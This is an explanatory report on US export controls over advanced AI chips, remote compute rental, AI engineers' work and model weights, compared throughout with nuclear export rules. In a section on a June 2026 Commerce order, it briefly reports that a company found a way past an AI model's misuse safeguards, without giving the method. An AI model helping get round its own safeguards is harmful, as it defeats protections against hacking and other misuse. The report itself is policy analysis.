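| D | Software | 3D001 and 4D090, software for developing or producing the chips and computers |
| E | Technology | 3E001 and 4E001, know-how for developing or producing them |

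BIS measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), much as the NRC measures nuclear material in effective kilograms:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second (in trillions) × length of the numbers in bits

Nvidia's H100, a common data center chip, performs about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Paragraph 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, roughly TPP per square millimeter, is at least 5.92. Without the second test, buyers could avoid the limit by combining many small chips.

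Some servers and software fall under older entries, often because they include encryption. BIS adds a ".z" paragraph to these entries so that the chip rules still apply. For example, Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) lists 5A002.z for equipment and 5D002.z for software.

The technology entries for these chips cover how to design and make them, but not how to train an AI model on them. Part 810 is broader, because it also controls know-how for operating a reactor. BIS listed some model weights as 4E091 under the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, but it never enforced that entry and has now removed it.

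Unlisted items usually don't need an export license. The main exceptions are exports to embargoed countries, to organizations on Commerce's Entity List, and for certain weapons and military uses.

### Where can a company ship advanced chips?

Factories in Taiwan make many of the chips that American companies design. The EAR still apply to these chips under the *foreign direct product rule*, which covers foreign-made goods produced with certain US technology or equipment.

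The current requirements come largely from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the rule raised the number of countries subject to a license requirement from about 40 to about 45. "Group D:5" in the table is Commerce's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran.

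| Destination or buyer | License for advanced chips and servers? | How officials review applications |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau | Yes | Case by case for the Nvidia H200 and weaker chips that meet set conditions; presumption of denial for stronger ones |
| Other Group D:5 countries | Yes | Presumption of denial under the 2023 rules |
| Companies based in Group D:5 or Macau, or with a parent there, in any country | Yes | Depends on the chip and destination |
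| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless the recipient and all users have advance approval | Presumption of approval |
| Other countries in groups D:1 and D:4, such as Egypt | Yes | Generally a presumption of approval under the 2023 rules |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the supplier reports monthly | No separate presumption announced |
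| Most other countries, such as Japan | No, unless the buyer or use triggers another rule | Not applicable |

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for exports of the H200 and equivalent chips to China, under conditions that include commercial availability in the United States. The H200 still needs a license because its TPP is more than three times the 3A090.a threshold. As with the 2018 nuclear policy, officials changed how they would decide applications but not which goods need a license. The more lenient policy still doesn't cover the newer Nvidia B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

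BIS added the five countries in November because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Singapore's 123 agreement does not change this. A supplier now needs a license to send B200 servers to a Singaporean company, but not to an American cloud company's subsidiary nearby.

Chinese companies could also design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. The November rule makes this harder by requiring chip factories and packaging companies to get a license to transfer certain advanced chips, unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the change also affects friendly countries. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized," so those that don't already have "approved" status face immediate disruption.

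### Is renting computing power an export?

Renting out computing capacity is not normally an export. BIS had long advised that it isn't, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this guidance as widely cited for cloud computing. A Chinese developer that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia, apparently within the law. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) observes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened.

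The November rule restricts this business by regulating what data centers do with the chips. Under the new Section 744.24 of the EAR, exporters of advanced chips need a license if they know the chips are going to a foreign data center that gives companies based in Group D:5 or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total, which equals 758 H100s or 334 B200s. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites.

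Suppose a data center in Singapore owns 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese developer. That is about 11.1 million TPP, below the threshold. If the developer later rents 800, the total rises to about 12.7 million, above the threshold. Although the chips haven't moved, BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Singapore, so the operator needs a license. This also applies to an American company's data center in Singapore, even though it could receive the chips without a license.

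The seller must find out who its customer's customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the control can also apply when the data center's direct customer isn't Chinese but trains or provides models for a Chinese company. If a data center will not or cannot give the seller enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use.

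These controls still apply to the chips after export, somewhat like US consent rights over nuclear fuel, but without a partner government's promises or IAEA inspections. The chip rule relies mainly on private companies to question one another about customers and computing use, both of which are easier to hide than a fuel shipment.

The license requirement has two important limits:

- It does not cover computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, as long as the company reports the arrangement to BIS.
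- It does not reach data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

Under the second limit, a Chinese company's supplier could need a license for 800 H100s in Singapore but not for 800 in Virginia. American authorities can inspect the Virginia site more easily, but the Chinese company would get the same computing power from either site.

Data centers that already exceeded the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions." BIS has said it will review applications case by case, but has not explained what would persuade it to approve one.

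### Did Commerce have the authority to do this?

BIS also claims that an older rule already restricted some of these rentals. Since October 2023, Section 744.23 has required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in Group D:5 or Macau. In November 2026, BIS announced that the requirement had always covered chips for a data center where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. The older rule has no 12-million threshold, so on this reading it could apply to a fairly small data center. BIS told companies that had broken the rule to report themselves.

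This is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let Commerce restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services. If BIS already had that power, it is unclear why it needed the bill. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past rentals "contestable."

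The new data center control has a better legal basis than the claim about the past. The chips are subject to the EAR, and Commerce has long controlled how buyers use exported goods, so a license condition on a chip's use is a fairly ordinary export control. The argument is weaker when a foreign operator, which may not have imported the chips itself, changes only which customer it serves. Courts may not settle the question soon, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most Commerce decisions under it from the usual form of judicial review.

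The Remote Access Security Act passed the House in January 2026, but WilmerHale reports that it had not become law by November 18. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### What may an AI engineer do for a foreign developer?

Like Part 810, the EAR cover **deemed exports** to foreign nationals in the United States and exempt lawful permanent residents and refugees. The rule applies to unpublished technology and source code, and Commerce treats sharing them with a foreign national as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

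An American chip company may need a license to give a Chinese engineer unpublished designs for an advanced chip, although Commerce has exempted deemed exports from some of its chip controls. An AI developer usually does not need a license to show her how it trains its models, because no entry on the control list covers that knowledge. Letting her run programs on an H100 does not count as releasing technology, because it doesn't teach her how to make the chip.

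The EAR also share Part 810's exclusions for published information and fundamental research. Researchers lose the fundamental research exclusion if they agree to keep results secret for commercial or national security reasons. A professor can publish a better training method even though Chinese developers will read it, but a company that keeps the same method as a trade secret cannot use either exclusion.

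**Section 744.6** requires "US persons" to get a license to support certain activities, even if they supply nothing subject to the EAR, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains. "US persons" are American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. "Support" includes doing a job or providing a service that the person knows may assist the activity.

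One group of restricted activities involves weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. In May 2025 Commerce warned that this could include an American helping to train an AI model for a company based in China or another Group D:5 country, if the American knows the model is for one of these purposes. A second group involves making advanced chips, or the machines for making them, in Group D:5 countries. In 2023 BIS adjusted these restrictions to protect Americans who work for companies based in the United States and closely allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

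For an American engineer who knows how to train large models, the rules usually allow her to:

- publish her methods, or explain published methods to a foreign developer;
- work for an AI company in London or Tokyo; and
- help a Chinese company train a civilian model, using her general skills and public information.

She would normally need a license to:

- help train a model that she knows is for Chinese military intelligence or a foreign nuclear weapons program;
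- help a Chinese factory produce advanced chips;
- give a Chinese developer unpublished designs for a controlled chip; or
- send unpublished American technology, even if it is unlisted, to most companies on the Entity List.

Sanctions, contracts or trade secret law might still stop her from doing something that the EAR allow.

Section 57b bans help with foreign reactors by default, but the EAR allow technical help unless a particular rule restricts it. A Chinese developer that cannot buy a B200 can therefore still hire an American who knows how to get better results from weaker chips.

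### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce used an export control to restrict access to two finished AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described an order to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards to limit misuse for hacking and other dangerous purposes. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

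*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which worried the government because it considered the method a route to Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Commerce let selected organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, inform the government of malicious activity, and work with it on standards for future models. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

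The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Lawfare wrote that Commerce had probably relied on the EAR, and that Commerce can impose a license requirement immediately and without public comment by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China.

Using a model over the internet is less clearly an export. An export of technology normally requires someone to send or release it, but a person who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog accepts that the answers themselves are released, but notes that the order targeted the models and did not identify any controlled answers. Commerce's theory is also hard to reconcile with its old advice that renting out computing power is not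 an export.

The order nevertheless worked within hours because Anthropic controlled the servers. Commerce could not have withdrawn the models so easily if foreign users had already downloaded the weights. But American customers lost access as well.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. No similar order appears to have become public by early December. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to administration-approved partners, but Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes this as a response to a government request.

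### What is controlled and what is not

| Item or activity | Main rule in December 2026 | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and servers | ECCNs 3A090, 4A090 and ".z" entries; Sections 742.6 and 744.23 | Most exports to countries outside the roughly 45, if no restricted company or use is involved |
| Renting computing power to companies based in Group D:5 or Macau | Section 744.24 above 12 million TPP; Section 744.23, as BIS reads it, above half of a data center's capacity | Data centers in the United States; smaller rentals abroad below both limits; reported recommender systems |
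| Unpublished know-how and software for making chips | ECCNs 3D001, 3E001, 4D090 and 4E001; deemed-export rule for technology and source code | Published information and fundamental research |
| Work by US persons | Section 744.6, for weapons of mass destruction, military intelligence and advanced chipmaking | Most civilian AI work, including for foreign developers |
| Unpublished methods for training AI models | No specific entry; limits on embargoed countries, listed organizations and certain uses | Most civilian transfers |
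| Model weights | No specific entry since November 2026; the same general limits | Most transfers |
| Using a model through the internet | No standing rule specific to AI models; Commerce can try to restrict a particular model by letter | Most ordinary use |

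## How do nuclear country tiers compare with those of the 2025 AI diffusion rule?

Both systems group countries by how much the United States trusts them. Since 2015, Part 810 has listed the countries where American companies can share ordinary reactor technology without applying for permission first. The AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, would have done something similar for advanced chips, but it would also have limited how much computing power most countries could buy. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed it in November 2026.

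### Why did the nuclear list change in 2015?

The 1986 version of Part 810 listed only the countries to which exports needed specific authorization, so a company could send ordinary reactor technology anywhere else without applying, even to a country that officials had never considered. In September 2011 the Energy Department proposed replacing that list with the present list of approved destinations.

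In its 2015 revision of the Code of Federal Regulations, the department explained that new countries had formed since 1986 and that some governments had little ability to stop proliferation on their own territory. Officials who keep a list of risky countries have to notice each new danger in time. A list of approved countries avoids that problem, but friendly countries have to wait until officials add them.

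Companies and universities objected strongly to the proposal. An association of university export control officers said it would reclassify 77 countries. EnergySolutions, a nuclear services company, feared that countries with decades of safe operation would take it as a sign that the United States now saw them as a potential liability. The Nuclear Energy Institute devoted 80 pages of its comments to the country classifications and argued that the department had not explained them properly.

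The department changed some of the classifications between its first and second proposals, held two public meetings and reopened the comment period, but it kept the new approach. It described general authorization as an administrative tool to avoid unnecessary reviews for countries that pose little or no proliferation risk and are known trading partners. By this reasoning, leaving a country off the list is not an accusation, because companies can still apply to work there. That is fair, but a company could lose a contract while it waits nine months for an answer.

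### How does a country get on the nuclear list?

To list a country, the Secretary of Energy applies the same "not inimical" test and involves the same agencies as for a single application. The Secretary makes the finding once, in advance, for all transfers of ordinary nuclear technology to that country. Officials do not examine each sale or collect specific assurances from the buyer's government, so a mistake about the country would affect many transfers.

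The department gave four examples of factors it considers: a 123 agreement, comprehensive safeguards, satisfactory experience with the country as a nuclear trading partner, and membership in nonproliferation treaties and other international arrangements. A group of utilities argued that countries such as Chile, Jordan, New Zealand and the Philippines should be included because they had joined the main nonproliferation arrangements. The department replied that treaty membership was important but not enough.

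A country usually needs a 123 agreement to be on the Part 810 list of generally authorized destinations. Vietnam joined the list in 2015 because its agreement had taken effect the previous October, and Croatia joined because it had become a member of EURATOM, which has an agreement. Thailand lost its place because its agreement had expired. But Norway stayed on the list with an expired agreement because it was negotiating a new one, and Mexico qualified through its agreement with the IAEA. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 'Generally Authorized' Destination List* (2026) is therefore a little too strict in saying that the list is limited to countries with 123 agreements.

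An agreement isn't sufficient either. India, China and Russia all had one in 2015, but the department kept them off the list, citing the reasons it gave in 2013. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons and are on the list, so weapons alone cannot explain the exclusion. Unlike most listed countries, India has refused to join the NPT and has uninspected facilities. China and Russia are NPT members but also military rivals of the United States, which gives officials a reason to review each transfer.

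The department can also list a country with conditions. It put Ukraine on the list in 2015 but required companies to give ten days' notice before starting any generally authorized activity there. The department wanted a chance to stop technology from going to the parts of Ukraine that the government no longer controlled.

The department added the Philippines and Singapore to the list in November 2025 and Thailand on May 14, 2026. Singapore had waited about 11 months after its 123 agreement took effect, and Thailand about ten. Morgan Lewis says companies with pending applications for ordinary reactor technology in Thailand can now withdraw them.

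The company selling a reactor to Singapore can now send ordinary designs to the utility and report the transfer afterward. It would still have to apply before sharing enrichment or reprocessing technology. These are the most dangerous technologies, and the list gives no country automatic access to them, not even the closest allies.

When a country loses its general authorization, companies do not have to stop work there at once. In 2015, companies with existing contracts in countries such as Thailand had until August 24 to apply for specific authorization, and could keep working until the Department of Energy decided.

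### What would the diffusion rule have done?

Before 2025, companies needed a license to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended this requirement to the whole world, with exceptions. Like the 2015 nuclear rule, it replaced a list of restricted countries with a list of favored ones.

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) summarizes the rule's three groups of countries. The favored group consisted of 18 allies, including Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The middle group of about 120 countries faced caps. The third group, which included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could not expect to receive advanced chips.

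A buyer in a favored country needed no license and faced no national limit if its headquarters were in the United States or a favored country. A company headquartered in Singapore therefore could not avoid the rule's restrictions by opening a data center in Germany.

Each middle country had an allocation of 790 million TPP, Commerce's measure of computing power, for 2025 through 2027. This was enough for:

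790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The same allocation would have covered only about 21,900 of the newer B200 chips. BIS would normally have approved license applications until a country reached its limit and refused them after that.

The rule also gave buyers in the middle countries other ways to get chips:

| Route | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a license | 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year | About 1,700 |
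| Ordinary licenses | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | About 49,900 |
| "National" validated end user | 5,064 million TPP for an approved company by the end of 2027 | About 319,900 |
| "Universal" validated end user | 7 percent of the company's own AI computing power in any one middle country, and 25 percent outside the favored countries in total | Depends on the company |

A *validated end user* is a company that BIS has checked in advance so that it can receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, it has to meet security and reporting conditions. A company from any country outside the third group could apply for national status. Universal status was open only to companies based in the United States or a favored country, and an American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

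Universal status could have let a large American cloud company put more computing power in a country than that country's entire allocation. A company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have put the equivalent of 70,000 in Singapore, while Singaporean companies buying under ordinary licenses would have had to share about 49,900.

A middle-tier country's government could also double the country's allocation, to the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, by reaching an arrangement with the United States on export controls and technology security.

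### From announcement to formal repeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to its guidance (BIS, 2025), the rule took effect on publication, but companies had 120 days, until May 15, to comply with most of it. They had a year to meet some of the conditions on validated end users.

Two days before the May deadline, the Trump administration said it was rescinding the rule. Commerce said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation," according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler promised a replacement.

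The rule stayed in the regulations after this announcement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would publish a formal rescission later. BIS published it 18 months later. Until then, the regulations still required a license to ship advanced chips to Switzerland, for example, and exporters had to rely on BIS's promise not to enforce the requirement. The rule had also added some of BIS's older guidance to the regulations, and Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear which of those parts still applied.

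Commerce sent a possible replacement to other agencies for review in late February 2026. As Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes it, the draft would have set requirements by the size of the purchase:

- Up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips: a faster approval process.
- Medium-sized installations: authorization before the company could apply for a license, disclosure of how it used the chips, and on-site inspections by US authorities.
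- 200,000 or more for one organization in one country: direct negotiations with the US government, national security assurances between governments, and investment by the buyer in American AI infrastructure.

Eastland (2026) reported in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* that approval would also have depended on agreements between governments. This draft resembled nuclear practice more than the diffusion rule did, because Part 110 also lets small amounts of material be exported without an application and requires an intergovernmental agreement for large ones. The investment requirement had no nuclear equivalent and would have made large projects much more expensive. Commerce withdrew the draft in March, and an official said it had only been preliminary.

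The interim final rule of November 2026 repealed the diffusion rule. According to Holland & Knight, it removed several provisions, including the exceptions for favored countries and small orders, and the validated end-user program for data centers. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips.

The new rule still treats countries differently, but it has no national caps. It again lists the countries to which chip exports need a license, an approach the Energy Department abandoned in its nuclear export rule in 2015. Most of the countries that had faced caps are not on the list.

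National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule includes a procedure for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to add countries in response to new risks. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. Its summary of the rule does not mention how a country such as Singapore could regain its former status.

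### How do the two systems compare?

| | Part 810 country list | AI diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for placement | 123 agreement, safeguards, nonproliferation record, experience as a trading partner | Alliance with the United States and confidence in a country's technology controls; arms embargoes for the lowest group |
| What a country's group changes | Whether a company can share ordinary technology without applying | Whether a company needs a license, and how much computing power it can send |
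| Numerical caps | None | 790 million TPP per middle country through 2027, with separate limits for approved companies |
| Route to promotion | Usually a 123 agreement, then a finding by the Secretary | A government arrangement doubled the national cap; companies could apply for validated status |
| Foreign commitments | Governments make binding promises, and IAEA inspectors check nuclear material | Mostly made by companies, with optional government arrangements |
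| Most sensitive items | Specific authorization for every country | Favored countries could buy the most powerful chips without a license |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Repealed; BIS never enforced the caps |

The diffusion rule's caps are the most important difference. Under Part 110, the quantity of nuclear material in an export determines how closely the government should examine it. The annual limits on general licenses work the same way, since a company that reaches one can still apply for a specific license. Neither the NRC nor the Energy Department limits the number of reactors for Poland, and a company that wants to build a tenth there has to pass the same tests as for the first.

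The diffusion rule had caps because Commerce wanted the largest AI systems to stay in the United States and allied countries, in addition to preventing misuse by particular buyers. For the same reason, the rule required American cloud companies to keep half of their computing power in the United States. Nuclear export law has no similar aim, since Congress wanted American suppliers to sell reactors abroad as long as buyers accepted the conditions.

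### Did the diffusion rule copy nuclear practice?

The nuclear country tiers and those of the 2025 AI diffusion rule look similar. Both systems gave trusted countries standing permission, exempted small quantities in some form, and made case-by-case review the starting point for everyone else. Both also allowed a government to improve its position by reaching an agreement with the United States.

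But the nuclear and chip lists did not treat most countries alike, which suggests that Commerce did not copy the nuclear one. Poland, Switzerland and Vietnam are approved destinations for ordinary reactor technology, but all three were in the middle group for chips. New Zealand was a favored country for chips, although the Energy Department had refused in 2015 to put it on the nuclear list. The diffusion rule also favored only ten of the European Union's 27 members, while Part 810 lists them all because the EURATOM agreement covers them together.

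The nuclear system also requires commitments from governments that the diffusion rule did not. A country normally gets on Part 810's list after its government has signed a binding agreement and accepted inspections, so inspectors and accounting rules are already in place when American technology arrives. Under the diffusion rule, a favored country did not have to sign anything new, and most of the detailed obligations fell on companies that wanted validated status.

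A simpler explanation is that Commerce adapted its own methods. It had long sorted countries into groups for export control and had used validated end users since 2007. The nuclear system may have influenced some officials, but the resemblance does not prove that it did. Most export control systems have to separate trusted buyers from others, so they tend to produce similar lists.

Recent decisions about Southeast Asia show that the two systems use different tests of trust. The Energy Department added Singapore to its nuclear list in November 2025 and Thailand in May 2026. In November 2026, BIS imposed new license requirements on chips for both countries. Chips for Indonesia and Brazil, which are also on the nuclear list, now need licenses too. These decisions don't necessarily contradict each other. The nuclear list is mainly a judgment about what a government will do with its civil nuclear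 program. BIS was worried that private companies would resell chips or rent them to Chinese customers, which could happen even if the government kept all its promises.

### The case against the caps, and the reply

The European Commission objected on the day Commerce announced the rule. Two commissioners, Maroš Šefčovič and Henna Virkkunen, argued that selling advanced chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They were also concerned that the rule treated EU members differently. Although the EU is a single market, the rule placed a limit on companies in Warsaw that their competitors in Berlin did not face.

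*BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports that the Trump administration's BIS later made a similar argument, saying the rule had harmed relations with partners by giving them "second-tier" status. EnergySolutions had made much the same complaint about the nuclear list, but countries left off that list had less to object to because they faced a slower process but no ceiling.

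Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, called the rule overreach. Ned Finkle, a vice president there, said it would restrict technology already common in gaming computers and weaken American leadership without improving security. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the security standards for data centers but opposed the limits on quantity. He warned that countries unsure of getting enough American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers.

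Defenders of the rule replied that the caps were generous. Few of the roughly 120 countries were likely to need 50,000 H100s by 2027, and an approved company could buy several times as many. They also doubted that China could replace American suppliers soon. Kessler, who had announced the rescission, gave that view some support in June 2025, when he told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese customers.

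Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025, but wanted middle-tier countries with strong safeguards to be able to get more chips through government agreements. It also thought the exemption for small orders was too large, because smugglers could split a big purchase into several orders of just under 1,700 H100s. Like Nvidia, Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since the caps would have limited the computing power of some potential foreign competitors.

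The diffusion rule's defenders seem to have been right about diversion. Four of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 are in Southeast Asia, and all five had been in the rule's middle tier. But this also supports a narrower rule than the one they defended, because BIS could restrict those five countries without limiting Portugal or Switzerland. However, BIS had to wait for signs of diversion before acting, and by then many of the chips had already arrived.

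The numbers chosen for the caps were also hard to justify. The NRC's limits for nuclear material reflect, at least roughly, how useful the material would be in a weapon. No similar calculation shows why a country should be safe with 49,900 H100s and not with 60,000. A cap could still slow the growth of foreign AI computing, but Commerce would have had to revise the numbers regularly as chips improved and developers needed more of them.

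How each agency made its rule probably affected how long the rule lasted. The Energy Department spent three and a half years on proposals, meetings and comments before it finished its list, and officials have since changed the list country by country. Commerce put the diffusion rule into effect in the last week of an administration and asked for comments afterward. The next administration was able to drop the rule before any company had to comply. A slower process might have produced a more durable rule, but chip exports would have continued under the old restrictions in the meantime. Three and a half years is also longer than the period the caps were supposed to cover.

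## Are model weights closer to equipment, material or technology?

Model weights are probably closest to technology, which is how the AI diffusion rule classified them. They are information, and anyone with a copy can make another. But they also resemble equipment, because they do useful work once loaded onto suitable chips, and they resemble material, because each set is a discrete product that is expensive to make. The best nuclear comparison is sensitive nuclear technology, the know-how that Congress placed under some of the same conditions as hardware.

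In the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why weights matter more than the rest of a model. Developers write the model's architecture, the arrangement of its mathematical operations, in computer code. Training then adjusts a huge set of numbers, the weights, until the model gives useful answers. Competitors can often find the architecture in published papers or reconstruct it, but they have to obtain a copy of the weights or do expensive training of their own.

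### What did entry 4E091 cover?

The 4 in 4E091 stands for computers and the E for technology. With some exceptions, the entry required a license to export certain model weights to any country. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), it applied to closed-weight models (those whose weights the developer has not published) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

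An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, counting each multiplication and each addition separately. If training achieves 40 percent of that speed, reaching the threshold takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is about 96 days on 30,000 H100s. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS believed in January 2025 that no existing model had reached this level but expected the most advanced ones to reach it soon.

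The NRC's effective kilograms are easier to check than training operations. An inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but cannot tell from a file of weights how many operations it took to train the model, so BIS would have had to rely on the developer's records. The number of operations is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and get some of the same abilities with much less computing.

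The entry did not cover published weights. It also excluded any closed model that took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that this let the threshold rise as developers published larger models. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer have needed a license.

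This makes sense, because there is little point in guarding weights if anyone can download better ones. But the test compared training effort, so an inefficiently trained published model could have exempted more capable closed models from control.

Developers could also build a closed model from published weights without a license, up to a limit on the extra training. The legal summaries differ on that limit. Mondaq gives 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the training, whichever is higher, while the National Law Review gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 25 percent.

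### Why did the rule reach models trained abroad?

BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. The rule, reproduced in the AI policy archive AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), treated the chips and computers that train a model as a plant, or part of one, and the weights as the plant's product. Weights above the threshold were subject to the EAR if the chips were, even if nobody in the United States had worked on the model.

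Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that had trained such a model on these chips. The company would have needed a US license to give the model to another Chinese company in China. Fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular purpose) or storing its weights with fewer bits would not have removed this requirement, because the rule also covered modified versions.

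A 123 agreement has a similar reach, since it covers plutonium that a partner makes in an American reactor with non-American fuel. But the partner's government has accepted that condition, and IAEA inspectors keep track of the plutonium. BIS claimed authority over foreign weights without the consent of foreign governments or inspectors to track the weights, and would have had trouble even learning of a transfer between two companies in Shenzhen.

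BIS never enforced this rule either, and removed it along with 4E091 in November 2026, as Holland & Knight reports.

### Is a model "technology" at all?

BIS called AI models "software programs" in the introduction to the diffusion rule, but classified their weights as technology. The EAR define a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Weights are numbers that a program uses, so they don't fit that definition very well.

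Model weights don't fit the definition of technology perfectly either. Under the 2018 export control law, technology means information "necessary" to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic never named that other item. If the letter targeted the models themselves, the firm says, this was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition mentions "models," but the word has been there since at least 1996 and did not refer to AI models.

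The letter relied partly on a power to set interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies, which again assumes that a model is technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce soon withdrew the license requirement, so the courts may never settle the question.

### How do weights behave in practice?

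The legal definitions leave room for argument, so it helps to ask what officials could do about each kind of item after export.

| Question | Equipment, such as a coolant pump | Material, such as enriched uranium | Technology, such as reactor designs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials count it? | Yes | Yes, by weight and enrichment | Documents only | Only the copies they know about |
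| Can the holder copy it? | Only by building another | No | Yes | Yes, exactly and cheaply |
| Can the holder return it? | Yes | Yes, until it is used | Documents, but not what people have learned | Yes, but may secretly keep a copy |
| Can inspectors check it? | Yes | Yes | With difficulty | At a known site, but they can't rule out hidden copies |
| Does use consume it? | It wears out slowly | Yes | No | No |
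| Can a buyer use it without much further skill? | No, it needs a plant and trained operators | No, it needs a reactor or a weapon design | No, it needs engineers and factories | Largely, with enough chips |

Weights resemble technology in the first five rows. Copying is the most serious problem. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The whole set takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. On a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data center, sending it takes:

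8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

That is about 13 minutes. A plant's accounts should show a loss if 3 kilograms of plutonium leave, but copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would not show anything missing.

The last row gives the strongest reason to treat weights as equipment. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, describes weights as essentially the model's "knowledge." An engineer has to understand a reactor drawing to use it, but a person can use the knowledge in weights by running them, without knowing how to train a model.

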